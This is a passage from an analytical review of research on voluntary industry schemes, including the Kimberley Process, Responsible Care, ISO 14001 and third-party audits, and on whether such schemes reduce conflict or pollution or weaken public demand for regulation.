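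The result also depends on shoppers being able to choose between labelled and unlabelled coffee on the same shelf. Buyers of mined diamonds have no such choice, because nearly all the stones come from countries in the Kimberley Process. Any gain in sales would come from people who would otherwise have bought a laboratory-grown stone or spent the money on something else, such as a holiday. The buyers of security services are embassies, aid agencies and mining companies, and where their rules require ICoCA membership, a firm outside the scheme cannot win the contract. Researchers could learn how much buyers that don't require membership value it by showing procurement officers pairs of bids that differ only in whether the firm is a member.

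Giving shoppers more information may not do much. Maximilian Muhn and three colleagues ran a randomised field experiment on how consumers use companies' disclosures. An article from the business school Chicago Booth quotes him as doubting that more disclosure aimed at consumers is the right way to make firms greener. The article also suggests that regulators could turn disclosures into labels, which are easier to remember. Labels would save shoppers effort, but shoppers would again be relying on a symbol without knowing what it is based on. If a scheme published its pass rates, procurement officers would probably use them more than people buying a ring would.

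### Whether voluntary action weakens demand for a law

Malhotra and colleagues tested the theory of pre-emption by describing hypothetical voluntary programmes to activists, the American public and government officials. They varied each programme's breadth (the share of an industry's firms that joined) and depth (how much each firm did). According to Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the programmes concerned six environmental issues, and one of the laws in question was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

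The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. Without a voluntary programme, their support for strict regulation averaged 69 out of 100. It fell by 20 points when all firms took deep action and by 14 when all took shallow action. When only half the firms joined, it fell by 2 or 3 points.

If activists had responded to the total amount of action, half the firms should have produced about half the effect:

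| Programme | Fall in support | Fall if activists had responded to total action |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, deep action | 20 points | 20 points |
| All firms, shallow action | 14 points | 14 points |
| Half the firms, deep action | 2 to 3 points | 10 points |
| Half the firms, shallow action | 2 to 3 points | 7 points |

Universal membership therefore mattered in itself. This makes sense because one purpose of a law is to bind firms that would otherwise do nothing, and a programme that every firm has joined appears to have dealt with them already. The depth of the action mattered much less: when firms acted together, shallow action had 70 percent of the political effect of deep action, presumably at a much lower cost.

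Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes also weakened demand for strict regulation among the public and officials, again most strongly when the whole industry took part. The effect on officials may matter most, because they can drop a proposal before voters hear of it.

These results complicate the advice of club theory, because a club that every firm has joined does less to attract customers but the most to reduce demand for legislation. An industry that wants to sell more should therefore keep its club exclusive, while one that wants to avoid legislation should recruit every firm and ask little of them. The Kimberley Process, with its broad membership and narrow definition of conflict diamonds, resembles a club designed to avoid legislation. Its founders may have had another reason for seeking broad membership, since a ban on trade with outsiders works only if nearly every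 country joins. ICoCA, which most signatories of the Code had not joined by 2014, should have reduced demand for legislation less, provided that officials knew how many had stayed out.

The experiment shows that voluntary action can reduce support for a law even among people who have been correctly informed about what firms did. That fall alone is not evidence of laundering, because participants got accurate information from the researchers, and it can be sensible to want less law when firms have already removed part of the harm. People who overestimate a programme might lower their support further, but that would need a separate test.

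Ordinary voters may not respond this way. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments on environmental, social and governance (ESG) efforts, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to represent the US population. The researchers preregistered both experiments, filing their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. They also told some that the company supported a deposit law for plastic bottles and others that it opposed one; it had done each in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and did not make the company more persuasive when it took a side.

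The other experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose this issue because few people have firm views on it and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. They described Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals and added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. This somewhat resembles a hybrid scheme, since a campaign group vouches for a company. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups, and by about 5 when they compared each person's own answers. The participants' other answers suggest why the rise was so small. People who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for a law, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated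 with less support.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the part of the earlier experiment in which the whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. The 3-point rise in the Walmart experiment was about a seventh of a standard deviation, so a standard deviation was roughly 21 points. On that scale, a 20-point fall like the one among Audubon affiliates would be very large, at nearly one standard deviation.

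The difference may lie in who answered. Audubon affiliates care about birds and bees, and many probably already wanted strict rules, so they had more support to lose. If so, a null result among the general public does little to reassure anyone worried about pre-emption, because laws on obscure subjects usually depend on the few people willing to organise rather than on the general public. In the pre-emption model, those few are the people firms have to satisfy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts help firms that lobby regulators directly, or divert activists from seeking laws to seeking promises from companies. The large effect among activists, however, comes from one experiment with hypothetical programmes and needs its own replication.

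The type of law also matters. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what firms had volunteered. In two studies, Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to adopt practices some had already chosen, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They tested whether corporate action makes a law seem unnecessary or makes people notice a problem that needs one. They found that a company's announcement can increase support for legislation, but the effect depends on a person's political orientation. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on commitments by individual firms, describe a moderate increase in support that was largest among conservatives. People who normally distrust regulation may take a company's decision as evidence that businesses can afford the rule.

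The two findings are compatible, because voluntary action could make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that goes further. In private security, this would mean that the Code helped governments write its terms into their contracts but weakened demand for a stricter treaty. Defenders of the Code could point to the contracts, and critics to the weaker demand for a treaty.

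Most of these researchers asked people only for their opinions. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also measured political donations. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, its researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured their donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for the law and may have increased it slightly. A replication in the United Kingdom gave similar results. An earlier draft, *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), reports that the Swiss sample had 2,051 participants and that they seemed to overestimate how much good the fund did.

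That detail separates two versions of the laundering charge, because participants apparently gave the fund more credit than it deserved but did not conclude that the country could do without a climate law. However, the experiment concerned people's own investments, not companies' promises, and it took place when the referendum campaign had already given most voters reasons to make up their minds. A proposal to widen the definition of conflict diamonds has never had that sort of publicity.

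### What an accusation of greenwashing changes

If voluntary schemes earn undeserved trust, exposing them might correct it. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) tested this on 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age in late 2019. Half the sample read about plastic packaging in shops and half about greenhouse gas emissions from imported cars. Within each half, some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, some the industry's voluntary efforts, and some those efforts followed by an accusation of greenwashing. About 350 people read each version.

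The text on voluntary efforts drew on real corporate statements. Participants read, for example, that retailers such as Migros and Coop had promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of Swiss households' plastic waste. The accusation looked like a magazine article headed "Paper is not better". According to the article, making disposable products from paper takes more water, energy and chemicals than making them from plastic, and claims of environmental friendliness are often a "bold lie". Kolcava hid the next-page button for 15 or 20 seconds so that participants would read the texts, then tested whether they had understood them.

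The accusation clearly reduced belief in self-regulation. On a seven-point scale, people who read it agreed less that the firms' measures were effective than people who read the neutral text, by 0.68 points, or about 41 percent of a standard deviation. They agreed more, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was not in the firms' economic interest. Support for new laws hardly changed, and the accusation had no significant effect on support for either compulsory reporting or direct regulation compared with the neutral text. The clearest change was among people who read about cars, where support for compulsory reporting was 0.27 points higher among those who read the accusation than among those who read only about the importers' efforts.

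The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. An accusation raised support for direct regulation of cars by an estimated 0.175 points, with a standard error of 0.135, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.44 points, or 7 points on a scale of 100. The experiment also could not rule out a small pre-emption effect. People who read only about voluntary efforts did not differ significantly in their support for law from those who read the neutral text, but a fall as large as the 14 points among Audubon affiliates would lie well outside the margin of error. For the public at large, Kolcava's results therefore agree with those of Kim and colleagues.

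Participants who read the companies' promises rated the industry's efforts as stronger but did not rate its measures as more effective, so the promises earned less credit than critics might expect. A sceptical public may put little trust in a company's unsupported word. That would explain why industries seek outside bodies to vouch for them, although Kolcava did not test whether a certificate would have worked better.

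Political views again made a difference. People on the left and people with strong environmental attitudes tended to support a law less after reading about voluntary efforts, and an accusation of greenwashing did not raise their support above the level among those who had read the neutral text. On the right, an accusation tended to increase support. Kolcava treats these patterns as exploratory because the experiment did not assign people their politics. They still fit the other results, in that voluntary action reassured committed environmentalists, as in the Audubon sample, and conservatives were more open to a law afterwards.

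Kolcava suggests two further reasons why the accusation had so little effect on support for regulation. Support for regulating disposable products already averaged 5.1 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. And people who read that retailers were greenwashing rated consumers' responsibility 0.42 points higher, as if they meant to solve the problem through their own shopping. Both reasons apply less well to the hybrid schemes, because most people have never thought about who licenses guards abroad, and consumers can't improve conduct at a checkpoint by changing what they buy. Kolcava calls for research on problems at the far end of supply chains, where consumers have less control, and diamond mining would be a good case.

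A damaging report on a scheme can make people trust it less without making them want anything in its place, which is discouraging for campaigners. Kolcava concludes that the public is unlikely to challenge broad but shallow voluntary action, even after critics denounce it. He recommends that governments set targets and deadlines, and impose binding rules if firms miss them.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

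The experiments on opinion don't show whether certificates are accurate. That depends heavily on the auditors, and in many schemes the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

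The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. Some plants, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

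Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce.

A favourable report from such an audit raised the chance that a plant complied from 41 percent to 44 percent at most. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied and 59 did not, and the auditors failed seven. Even if all seven were real offenders, the auditors passed the other 52 offenders, or 88 percent of the 59, and only 41 of the 93 plants that passed complied.

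Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. If that reduction applied equally to particulates and the plants had changed nothing, the auditors would have wrongly passed about 10 plants instead of 52, and a plant with a favourable report would have had an 80 percent chance of being compliant. In fact, the plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

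This experiment is the strongest experimental support for the defenders' claim that outside checks can raise the baseline, because the researchers measured conduct directly. It also supports the critics, since the old system had private experts and official reports, yet its findings were almost meaningless. Because the reform combined four changes, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still invent numbers to save effort if nobody repeated the measurements.

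More inspections are not enough by themselves to make plants comply. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes an experiment that doubled the rate of official inspections at Gujarat plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The researchers blamed poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves.

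The worst polluters in Gujarat also had a reason to fear an honest report, because it went to a regulator that could close them down. ICoCA, which relies on outside auditors to examine its members' systems, can suspend or expel a company but cannot shut it. A security company would therefore fear an honest audit mainly where clients or governments insist on membership. The Gujarat reform took away a choice from the plants. Kimberley governments still have a similar choice, because they can refuse a review visit, and removing it would require their agreement.

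## Statistical studies of what members did differently

The defenders' best statistical evidence concerns the Kimberley Process. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) report in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* that battles became much rarer in the parts of Africa where people can dig for alluvial diamonds once governments began to certify the trade. They compared places likely to have diamonds with places that are not, rather than member countries with non-members, because countries choose whether to join and nearly every major African producer joined at the start.

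### Battles near diamond rivers

Binzel and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and kept 10,128 of them, after dropping slivers of coast and squares with missing data. In 689 of these squares, geology favours alluvial diamonds. This measure comes from Rigterink's *Diamonds, Rebels, and Farmers*, which located diamond-bearing rock in areas of very old crust and followed the nearby rivers downstream for up to 600 kilometres. Geology is a better guide than a list of mines, because fighting can open or close a mine and small pits often go unrecorded. Some of the 689 squares presumably have no diggers, which would make the estimated effect too small.

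For each cell and year from 1997 to 2013, the researchers noted whether at least one battle took place:

| Period | Diamond cells with a battle in an average year | Other cells with a battle in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Before the scheme, about 59 of the 689 diamond cells saw a battle in a typical year. In the four years from 2002, the average was about 26 a year. The share of cells with a battle therefore fell by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points in the other cells. Subtracting the smaller fall from the larger, a method known as difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of 4.3 points, provided that the share would have changed equally in both kinds of cell without the scheme.

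The full analysis does the same thing in one equation:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ᵢ + *φ*ₜ + Σₖ *β*ₖ(*D*ᵢ × *P*ₖₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *Y* is 1 if cell *i* had a battle in year *t* and 0 otherwise. *δ* accounts for all of a cell's permanent features, such as its distance from the sea, and *φ* accounts for anything that affected the whole continent in a given year. *D* marks the diamond cells, *P* marks each four-year period, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. Each *β* measures how much the gap between diamond cells and the rest had changed since 2001, the reference year. For 2002 to 2005 the gap had narrowed by 5.5 points, which Binzel and colleagues describe as more than halving the frequency of conflict.

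The estimated effect then grows to 6.5 points in 2006–2009 and 7.2 points in 2010–2013. The last increase occurred even though battles became more common in diamond areas after 2009, because they became much more common elsewhere. Wars in countries without diamond deposits, such as the one that began in Libya in 2011, make the diamond cells look safer by comparison.

Several checks support the main result. Binzel and colleagues ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Gold diggers in Africa use much the same simple methods as diamond diggers, but the Kimberley Process does not cover gold. If something else had calmed mining areas in general, places suited to alluvial gold should have become more peaceful too. They found no such change across 4,405 gold cells, either before or after 2002. Using a second conflict database, which includes only conflicts with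 at least 25 deaths in a year, they estimated a fall of 5.1 points instead of 5.5. To exclude the effect of reforms aimed at industrial mining, they also dropped cells where companies might mine diamonds from hard rock, and the estimate was 4.4.

They also compared each diamond district only with other districts of the same country in the same year, so a ceasefire that calmed a whole country evenly would not count as an effect of the scheme. The estimate fell to 4.5 points for 2002–2005 and 2.9 for 2010–2013, and both remained statistically significant. The drop in the later figure suggests that much of the apparent growth in the effect came from wars in countries with few or no diamonds.

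### The scheme or the peace

The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, the two most closely associated with rebel diamonds, both ended in early 2002. Angola's ended suddenly after soldiers killed the rebel leader in February. Guidolin and La Ferrara, in *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not*, treat his death as a surprise to investors and find that shares in companies with diamond concessions in Angola then did about 4 percentage points worse than expected. The Kimberley participants did not ask countries to start issuing certificates until March, and the scheme formally began in January 2003.

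Binzel and colleagues date the scheme's effects from 2002 because the March request asked governments that were ready to issue certificates to do so at once, and the rest by June. This is reasonable, since traders might change their behaviour before a deadline. But their yearly estimates already show a fall of 4.2 points in 2002, about three-quarters of the average for the four years. The end of two wars could easily have caused such a large fall so soon, whereas an unfinished certificate system would have had to work remarkably fast to do so.

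They therefore repeated the analysis without Angola and Sierra Leone. The estimate for 2002–2005 halved to 2.8 points and was only marginally significant, but the timing fits the scheme better. The falls in 2002 and 2003 become too small to distinguish from chance, while there are clear falls of 3.4 points in 2004 and 4.1 in 2005. A certification scheme that took a year or two to organise could produce that pattern.

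The choice of reference year weakens even this result. In the sample without Angola and Sierra Leone, the gap between diamond cells and others was 1.8 points wider in 2001 than on average over the previous four years. Part of the later fall may only be a return to normal after a bad year. Subtracting that difference from the published estimates gives the change since 1997–2000:

| Analysis | Fall by 2002–2005, measured from 2001 | Fall by 2002–2005, measured from 1997–2000 | Fall by 2010–2013, measured from 1997–2000 |
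|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 5.5 points | 4.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Allowing for each country's own changes | 4.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | 2.8 points | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |

The table of results gives no margins of error for the last two columns. The gap for 1997–2000 as a whole does not differ significantly from the 2001 gap in any of these analyses, so 2001 is an acceptable reference year. Still, a single year is an unreliable reference point, and the immediate effect may have been close to zero outside Angola and Sierra Leone.

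Leaving out those two countries does not remove every peace settlement either. The warring parties in the Democratic Republic of the Congo agreed to share power at the end of 2002, and Liberia's war ended in 2003. Both countries have alluvial diamonds. Civil war began in Côte d'Ivoire, which also has alluvial diamonds, in September 2002, and that would instead make the scheme look less effective than it was.

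Allowing for each country's own changes doesn't completely solve the problem either. Suppose 30 percent of a country's diamond districts and 10 percent of its other districts see battles each year, until the rebel leader dies and all the fighting stops. Battles fall by 30 points in the diamond districts and 10 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the certificates is 20 points, even though the leader's death ended the fighting. Peace reduces battles most in the places where people were fighting, and in these wars they were often fighting near diamonds. Binzel and colleagues report the two checks separately, so their results don't show how much of the effect would remain with both applied at once.

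The gold test makes it unlikely that mining areas in general grew calmer, but it doesn't separate the scheme's effect from the effect of a few diamond-financed wars ending. About 43 percent of the cells in the study are suited to gold, so gold areas resemble Africa as a whole, and the end of those wars would barely change their average.

UN sanctions are another rival explanation. The Security Council had required certificates for Angolan diamonds since 1998 and for Sierra Leonean diamonds since 2000. In 2001 it banned Liberian diamonds, which often came from Sierra Leone's rebels. Smugglers widely evaded these measures, but even a poorly enforced embargo lowers the price rebels can get. If the sanctions weakened the rebels, then certifying diamonds works, but the Kimberley Process deserves less of the credit.

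Fighters who lose their income may also move. If rebels driven out of a diamond valley fight the same battle in the next valley, conflict falls in the diamond cells and rises elsewhere. Because there are 9,439 other cells, the rise hardly changes their average, and the study would show a reduction in conflict even though Africa had just as many battles.

The outcome measure matters most for the laundering charge. In the database, a battle is a clash between two organised armed groups. Binzel and colleagues left out the separate category of violence against civilians, which includes soldiers shooting at unarmed diggers, as happened in Zimbabwe's Marange fields, and mine guards beating trespassers. They chose battles to match the scheme's own definition of conflict diamonds, which is the right choice for judging whether the scheme did what it promised. But this measure can't show whether "conflict-free"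 diamonds are free of violence, as a shopper might take the term to mean. An armed group in undisputed control of a mine also produces no battles, however it treats the people who dig there.

The data end in 2013, the year rebels seized power in the Central African Republic, where diamonds again helped to pay for a war. The study may also still change. Binzel and colleagues first circulated it in 2023 as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, and in June 2026 the index IDEAS still listed it only in that form. Journal referees may not have reviewed it yet, and they might well ask for the two checks together.

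The scheme probably had some effect on conflict. Outside Angola and Sierra Leone, diamond areas had fewer battles relative to other areas for a decade after 2004, and the peace settlements of 2002 and 2003 don't obviously explain why that lasted. But the claim that the scheme more than halved the frequency of fighting depends heavily on two wars that ended before the scheme formally began in January 2003.

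### Trade, and the start and length of wars

If the scheme reduced fighting, it presumably did so by making rebel diamonds harder to sell. Borsky and Leiter (2022) come closest to testing this in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. They found that two countries trade more rough diamonds when both belong to the scheme. The increase did not depend on the exporting country's wealth, and small traders benefited as well as the big trading centres. War reduces a country's exports, and it reduced diamond exports more under the scheme.

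Some of the gain from membership is almost automatic, since members may not trade with outsiders. It is still a real reward, and the risk of losing it gives a country a reason to keep its paperwork in order. The larger penalty for countries at war is what defenders would hope to see, but trade statistics omit smuggled stones. If a digger in a war zone carries his diamonds over the border and a dealer there exports them with local papers, the country at war appears to export less and its neighbour more, though the same fighters get paid. Rebels evaded the earlier UN sanctions this way.

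Ian Heffernan's unpublished *Peace Diamonds* (2016) compared whole countries and, according to Binzel and colleagues, found that the scheme reduced conflict in those with alluvial deposits. He used a synthetic control, a mix of other countries weighted to have about as much conflict as the diamond countries before the scheme, and looked at whether the two diverged afterwards. This avoids having to find one country that resembles Angola, but it can't separate the scheme's effect from the effect of Angola's war ending in the same year. *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), by Nicolas Berman and colleagues, found no substantial effect of the scheme, but it studied industrial mines, which rebels have rarely been able to run.

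McCormick (2015), in the University of Nevada master's thesis *Diamonds, the Kimberley Process, and Civil War in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found no significant effect of the scheme on whether a civil war broke out, but found that wars in diamond-producing states became shorter. This makes some sense, because a rebellion can begin with a grievance and a few weapons but needs an income to last. However, civil wars are rare enough that a decade of data from one region contains few outbreaks, so the thesis could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. The finding on length has the same difficulty with the wars of 2002.

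The link between diamonds and war is less certain than the phrase "blood diamonds" implies. *A Diamond Curse?* (Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore 2005) found a strong association between alluvial diamonds and the outbreak of civil war, but the results were mixed after controlling for the usual causes of civil war. Rigterink found that higher diamond prices make violence less intense overall, because people can earn more by digging than by joining a rebellion, but concentrate the remaining violence near the deposits, where there is more to loot. A scheme that lowers the price of uncertified stones could therefore reduce violence in the diamond fields but also make honest diggers poorer if they sell outside the official system. The study of battles in diamond cells would detect only the first effect.

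### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

Researchers can compare individual members with non-members in the chemical industry, which they cannot do for diamonds. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers the industry from 1987 to 1996. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. The code on waste required "ongoing reduction", which King and Lenox point out a company could have met by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider checked the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but never did so for poor performance.

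King and Lenox could measure conduct because American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that one pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected from its size and line of business.

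Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong, as adverse selection predicts. Larger companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong, and they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. That matters for the charge of laundering, because a big company with a famous brand may join to protect a reputation it has earned.

After 1990, Responsible Care members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies. But that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. King and Lenox conclude that the program probably did not speed up its members' improvement, and are less sure that it slowed them down.

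Dirtier companies generally improved faster over the following year, whether from outside pressure or because an accident had raised the previous year's emissions. The programme had attracted dirtier companies, which had room for easy progress, but the researchers controlled for starting emissions, which should have made the comparison fair. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look worse from the start.

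The industry's total toxic emissions meanwhile fell by nearly half, which gives defenders of Responsible Care their best argument. Companies outside the programme began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had stayed out. If so, it improved the industry's performance through companies that never joined, and comparing members with non-members would make that benefit look like a failure.

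Regulation may be a simpler explanation for at least some of the improvement. Congress was amending the Clean Air Act around the time the industry wrote its codes. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) observes that Responsible Care has much in common with the accident-prevention duties that Congress eventually imposed. Once the law requires every company to list its hazardous chemicals and plan for accidents, a voluntary programme with similar contents adds less. Responsible Care may also have influenced the law, in which case members helped extend similar duties to non-members, which neither group would have wanted.

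The findings on emissions settle only one part of the laundering charge. If membership caused no improvement, a fully informed public would not have trusted members more for joining, so any reputation they gained from it was undeserved. But King and Lenox didn't measure whether members gained any. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, the programme's first full year, and a slogan may have done little to reverse that.

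From 2005, the association required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. This was close to the reform King and Lenox had hoped for, and it allowed a direct test of whether outside audits make members behave better. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared plants in the programme with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Because members had chosen to join, the study corrected for self-selection with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not affect its emissions directly. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

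The same change did not clearly prevent accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, while plants produce emissions every day, so this study could more easily have missed a real improvement than the emissions study could.

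The auditors checked a company's management system. A plant can have a complete set of procedures, follow all of them and still release as much benzene as before. Organisation scholars describe this as a gap between means and ends. ICoCA's certification also concentrates on systems and policies, so these two results are a reason to doubt that certified guards must behave better.

### Three programmes with different designs

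The environmental standard ISO 14001 also certifies management systems rather than results, yet it has a better record. To be certified, a facility must hire an outside auditor, and it can lose the certificate if later audits go badly. It does not have to publish the auditors' findings. In a paper that helped to establish club theory, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental regulations.

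Well-run facilities probably find both the certificate and the law easier to comply with, which makes the programme's own effect hard to isolate. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to join along with its effects. That correction depends on finding something that pushes a facility to join and has no other connection with compliance. Their outcome measure, legal compliance, also favours the programme, since a management system is largely a way of keeping track of legal duties. A facility could stop missing deadlines and filing late reports without cutting its emissions by much. In separate work they found lower emissions too, which makes it less likely that members improved only their paperwork.

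The UN Global Compact asks much less of its members. Companies pledge to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and publish a yearly progress report. The Compact removes companies that fail to report, but nobody audits the reports. *Bluewashing the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) compared members with non-members among about 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010. Members did worse on the parts of human rights and environmental performance that cost money, and better only on superficial matters.

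The laundering charge predicts this pattern, though selection could produce some of it. A company that expects criticism over its foreign factories has more reason to sign up, and a large multinational attracts more scrutiny than a regional firm that behaves no better. Outside ratings of conduct depend partly on what journalists and campaigners choose to investigate. Selection is a weaker explanation for the contrast between cheap and costly improvements, because heavier scrutiny should have made members look worse on both.

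Through its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies in 1991 to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The programme had no audits or penalties of its own. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that companies that joined reduced their pollution and that regulators then inspected them less. Companies seem to have joined partly because they expected fewer inspections. Fewer inspections are a reputational gain by the definition used here, and members appear to have done something to earn them.

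Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, however, concluded in 2007 that the programme accounted for only a very small part of the reductions at participating plants. The targets counted from 1988, so companies could include cuts they had made before the programme existed. The law was also already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, so companies could promise cuts they would have had to make anyway.

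### Whether enforcement explains the results

Club theory predicts that members improve most where a programme audits them and punishes offenders. The studies line up with that prediction only in part:

| Programme | Outside audit | Penalty for poor conduct | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | None | Expulsion, never used | No faster improvement in emissions, possibly slower |
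| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Required | Loss of certification | No discernible effect of the audits on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Required | Loss of the certificate | Better legal compliance |
| UN Global Compact | None | None, but removal for not reporting | Worse on costly measures, better on superficial ones |
| 33/50 | None, though the law required public reports of emissions | None | Lower emissions, but researchers disagree on how much the programme contributed |

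Setting aside early Responsible Care, whose members had public data but no common target, the programmes without audits or public data did badly. ISO 14001 had audits and did well. But Responsible Care added audits in 2005 with no visible benefit, and 33/50 may have worked without any. Each result also comes from a different outcome, measured by different people, and five cases are too few to separate the influence of audits from that of the programmes' other differences.

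The presence of a regulator may matter more than an audit. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) sort voluntary programmes by the reward or threat behind them. Some let a company with a clean certificate delay inspections and possible fines, while agencies in Japan and Europe have used the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join. In the 33/50 programme, the organisation that asked for cuts also sent the inspectors. King and Lenox make a similar point about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plants with a good safety record. It twice showed its assessments of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered one shutdown. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a firm is doing and have no stake in hiding it. Responsible Care's auditors after 2005 were outsiders, but they were informed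 mainly about procedures and could do no more than withhold a certificate.

It also matters how much members must give up to meet a standard. The Global Compact's members made the cheap improvements and avoided the expensive ones. The Kimberley Process has weak means of disciplining participants, but it may have had the most dramatic effect of all these programmes. Binzel and colleagues suggest a reason, citing Nina Engwicht's research on Sierra Leone. Strict enforcement may not be essential if governments can keep rebel diamonds out of the official market by other means, formal or informal. Most governments already wanted to cut off the income of rebels trying to overthrow them. The scheme, with its narrow definition of conflict diamonds, required them to do this and gave them the help of foreign customs officers.

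By the same reasoning, widening the definition to include state violence would probably achieve little if the rules stayed the same. A government whose own soldiers profit from a diamond field has no such interest in reporting them. The scheme would become more like early Responsible Care, in which members judged their own conduct and nobody could punish them.

None of these studies covers private security companies. Self-selection would also affect a comparison of ICoCA members with non-members, but researchers could avoid this by using government contracts. When a large government client begins to require membership, some companies join because of the requirement and not because of their own conduct. Researchers could compare those companies with similar ones that worked for other clients, before and after the requirement. They would still need a record of how guards behave. King and Lenox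 could study chemical plants because the law made every plant publish its emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Security companies have no comparable obligation to publish how often their guards open fire.

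## The Kimberley Process record since 2003

Researchers who found fewer battles near diamond-bearing rivers counted only clashes between armed groups. Their result therefore leaves out shootings of unarmed diggers by soldiers, such as those in the case that most damaged the Kimberley Process's reputation.

### Marange

In June 2006 people found diamonds in Marange, a poor district of eastern Zimbabwe. By October 2008 more than 35,000 people were digging or dealing there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009). Late that October the army seized the fields and killed more than 200 people. *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* (Campbell, 2011) reports that some of the gunfire came from helicopters. Soldiers then made adults and children dig for them, and beat and tortured villagers.

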